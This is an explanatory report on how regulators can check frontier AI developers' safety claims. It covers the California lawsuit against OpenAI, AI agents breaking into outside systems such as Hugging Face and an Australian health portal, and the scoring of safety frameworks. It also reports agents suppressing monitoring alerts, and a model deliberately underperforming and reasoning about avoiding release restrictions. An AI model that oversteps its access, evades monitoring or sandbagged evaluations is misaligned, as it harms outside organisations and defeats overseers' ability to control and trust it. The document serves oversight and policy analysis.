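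The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. The company told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. But the complaint says that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and supplied mostly public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says that it has briefed the office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the one involving Hugging Face, according to Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*. Without descriptions of the incidents, nobody outside the company can judge that claim or tell whether the incidents were brief lapses or serious intrusions, which would call for different responses.

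### Who revealed the incidents

After Hugging Face, several more incidents became public, at OpenAI and at its rivals:

| Incident in 2026 | Who brought it to light | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | Days |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian health portal, June | OpenAI, which told the Australian government | Two to three months |
| A Gemini model enters other organizations' systems, May | A press report, which Google then confirmed | Three to five months |
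| Anthropic models breach three organizations, from April | Anthropic | Up to four months |
| OpenAI agents behave unexpectedly on US government websites | OpenAI | Not known |

The Australian portal held health statistics and was reportedly part of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly learned of the intrusion in August and told the government on September 10. If those dates are right, OpenAI took at least a month to discover what its agent had done, and then another 10 to 40 days, depending on when in August it found out, to tell the government. The first delay casts doubt on any claim that OpenAI was monitoring its agents closely. A deadline for reporting incidents can shorten only the second delay, because a developer can't report something it hasn't noticed.

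The Google case is weaker evidence about monitoring, because it isn't clear when the company learned of the intrusions. *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*, a German-language wire report on cash.ch, confirms that Google's models, like those of Anthropic and Meta, entered other companies' systems during tests. Google reportedly confirmed the May intrusions only after journalists wrote about them in September. It may have known about them for months and not disclosed them, or learned of them only shortly before the journalists did. An auditor could find out by checking when staff first opened a file on the incident.

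Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, according to The Next Web. Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic's cases went back to April. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted the others to search their records, or to fear that someone else would. A disclosure made just after a rival's announcement is weaker evidence of candour than an unprompted one.

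OpenAI continued to disclose problems after the attack. CBS News reports in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the company's own review found agents interacting unexpectedly with websites run by the SEC and the Census Bureau. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The Attorney General then used that admission in his lawsuit.

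A developer that had searched its records less thoroughly would have given the state less to use. If regulators act mainly on what companies find and admit, they reward companies that don't search. Regulators could require every frontier developer to search its logs for the same kinds of incident over the same period, and then audit some of the searches that found nothing.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

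Many published safety frameworks contain few commitments that an outsider could check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria drawn from established risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they recorded a score, the passage that supported it and their reasoning.

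Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion:

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
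| Overall | 18% | 54% |

A company could triple the median score by copying what its competitors already promise. This peer ceiling shows that companies have room to improve even if aviation is an unfair standard for a young industry.

The companies scored lowest in areas that matter for audits. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without a measurable definition. Most frameworks also use phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development, so an auditor can't show that a company broke its commitment. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

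These scores measure what companies wrote down. Stelling and colleagues warn that practice may differ, that they checked whether a commitment existed and not how good it was, and that scoring involves judgement. A company that scored 8% could be more careful in practice than one that scored 34% but ignores its own document. The scores help a regulator see where it must ask for a precise claim before it has anything to audit, but they don't show which developers are honest.

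Completeness is harder to score because there is no agreed list of what a report should contain. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice specifies what developers should disclose about models they use internally. They propose a list that includes how long a model runs without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors. If such a list were in force, a regulator could treat a missing answer as an omission, but until then a developer can reasonably say that nobody asked for the information.

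### When outsiders checked the evidence

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk, the danger that a model will secretly undermine the company's own work. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues describe how Anthropic shared existing internal documents and answered METR's questions in writing and in conversation. In its 2025 review, METR broadly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but had reservations about some of the evidence and reasoning. In such a review, the reviewer can test an argument thoroughly but is less able to discover what the company left out, because the company supplies the documents.

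The GPT-5.3-Codex system card includes two outside evaluations that support different conclusions. Irregular, a security company, found that the model succeeded in 86% of attempts at simulated network attacks but solved none of the challenges in a separate test of longer, multi-stage operations. Apollo Research gave the model 0.88 out of 1 for its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo also found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose, and in some cases it wrote in its reasoning about avoiding restrictions on its release. This matters to the SB 53 dispute because low scores on substitute tests are less reassuring if a model sometimes underperforms on purpose.

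OpenAI published other unflattering results in the same document. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking part of its cyber safeguards and found six methods that reliably got past it on every example they were given. OpenAI judged that this was no reason to delay the release and said it would fix the problems. It also disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 challenges in one benchmark because of technical difficulties.

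But readers get Apollo's and Irregular's findings from OpenAI's summary. OpenAI also withheld a fuller internal report on its safeguards, partly because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason not to publish the report, but it doesn't justify withholding it from a regulator.

### Why these cases don't give a rate

Counting the known cases can't establish how often developers make false claims, because some false claims go unnoticed and some are much easier to notice than others. Suppose one company makes ten false claims, each with a 10% chance of exposure, and another makes two, each with a 50% chance. On average, each company will have one known case, although the first made five times as many false claims.

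The number of test runs is also missing, so OpenAI's 80 losses of control might have occurred in thousands of runs or in millions. Without comparable counts from other developers, readers can't tell from the figure whether OpenAI is less careful than its rivals or has searched harder for such incidents.

Random audits would solve this problem because the regulator would know each claim's chance of selection. In the earlier example, five developers make 150 claims between them, and auditing 30 at random would cost $60 million. If the audits found three false claims, the best estimate would be that 10% of all the claims were false, though the true figure could plausibly be from 3% to 25%. If the audits caught only half of the false claims they examined, the estimate would double to 20%.

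The same audits would let the regulator estimate how many false claims the other channels miss. Suppose journalists, victims and employees had already exposed one of the three false claims in the sample. That would suggest that these channels find about a third of false claims, so if five cases among the 150 were publicly known, the estimated total would be about 15. An estimate based on three claims is very rough, but it would improve as the regulator added results from later years. Tips alone can't provide this estimate, because they don't reveal how many false claims produced no tip.

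### What incident reports and insiders add

Tips and incident reports still help the regulator choose which claims to audit. Suppose 5% of low-risk claims are false, and the regulator receives tips about half of the false claims and, mistakenly, about 5% of the true ones. A claim that draws a tip then has a 34% chance of being false. If exposing a false claim is worth 40, as in the earlier calculation, auditing a claim that drew a tip gains the regulator almost 14 on average and costs 2.

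A regulator can also use an incident report to choose which claims to audit at other companies. Once one developer's agents have escaped from a supposedly isolated environment, every developer's claim about isolation is worth checking, especially since the summer's other breakouts involved the same kind of assurance. Auditing that claim at every company also avoids singling out the one that reported.

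Employees can reveal things that leave no trace outside the company, such as a skipped test or a warning that managers ignored. No employee is publicly credited with revealing any of the incidents in the table, though the states' letter cites a Reuters report, attributed to unnamed sources, that OpenAI failed to notice the Hugging Face attack for a week. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the California Attorney General's office has invited anyone with relevant knowledge to come forward, after failing to get answers to its detailed questions. The lawsuit could force OpenAI to hand over internal records, though Myrow notes that a settlement before trial might keep them from public view.

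A regulator with good tips might stop auditing claims that draw none. In the example, a claim without a tip has only a 2.7% chance of being false, so auditing it gains 1.1 on average, less than the audit costs. A regulator that had not committed to its audit rule would therefore skip such claims. Tips this frequent would still deter most developers on their own, as shown earlier. But at a secretive company, the chance of a tip could fall below the 20% needed for deterrence, and the regulator would no longer be auditing the company's untipped claims.
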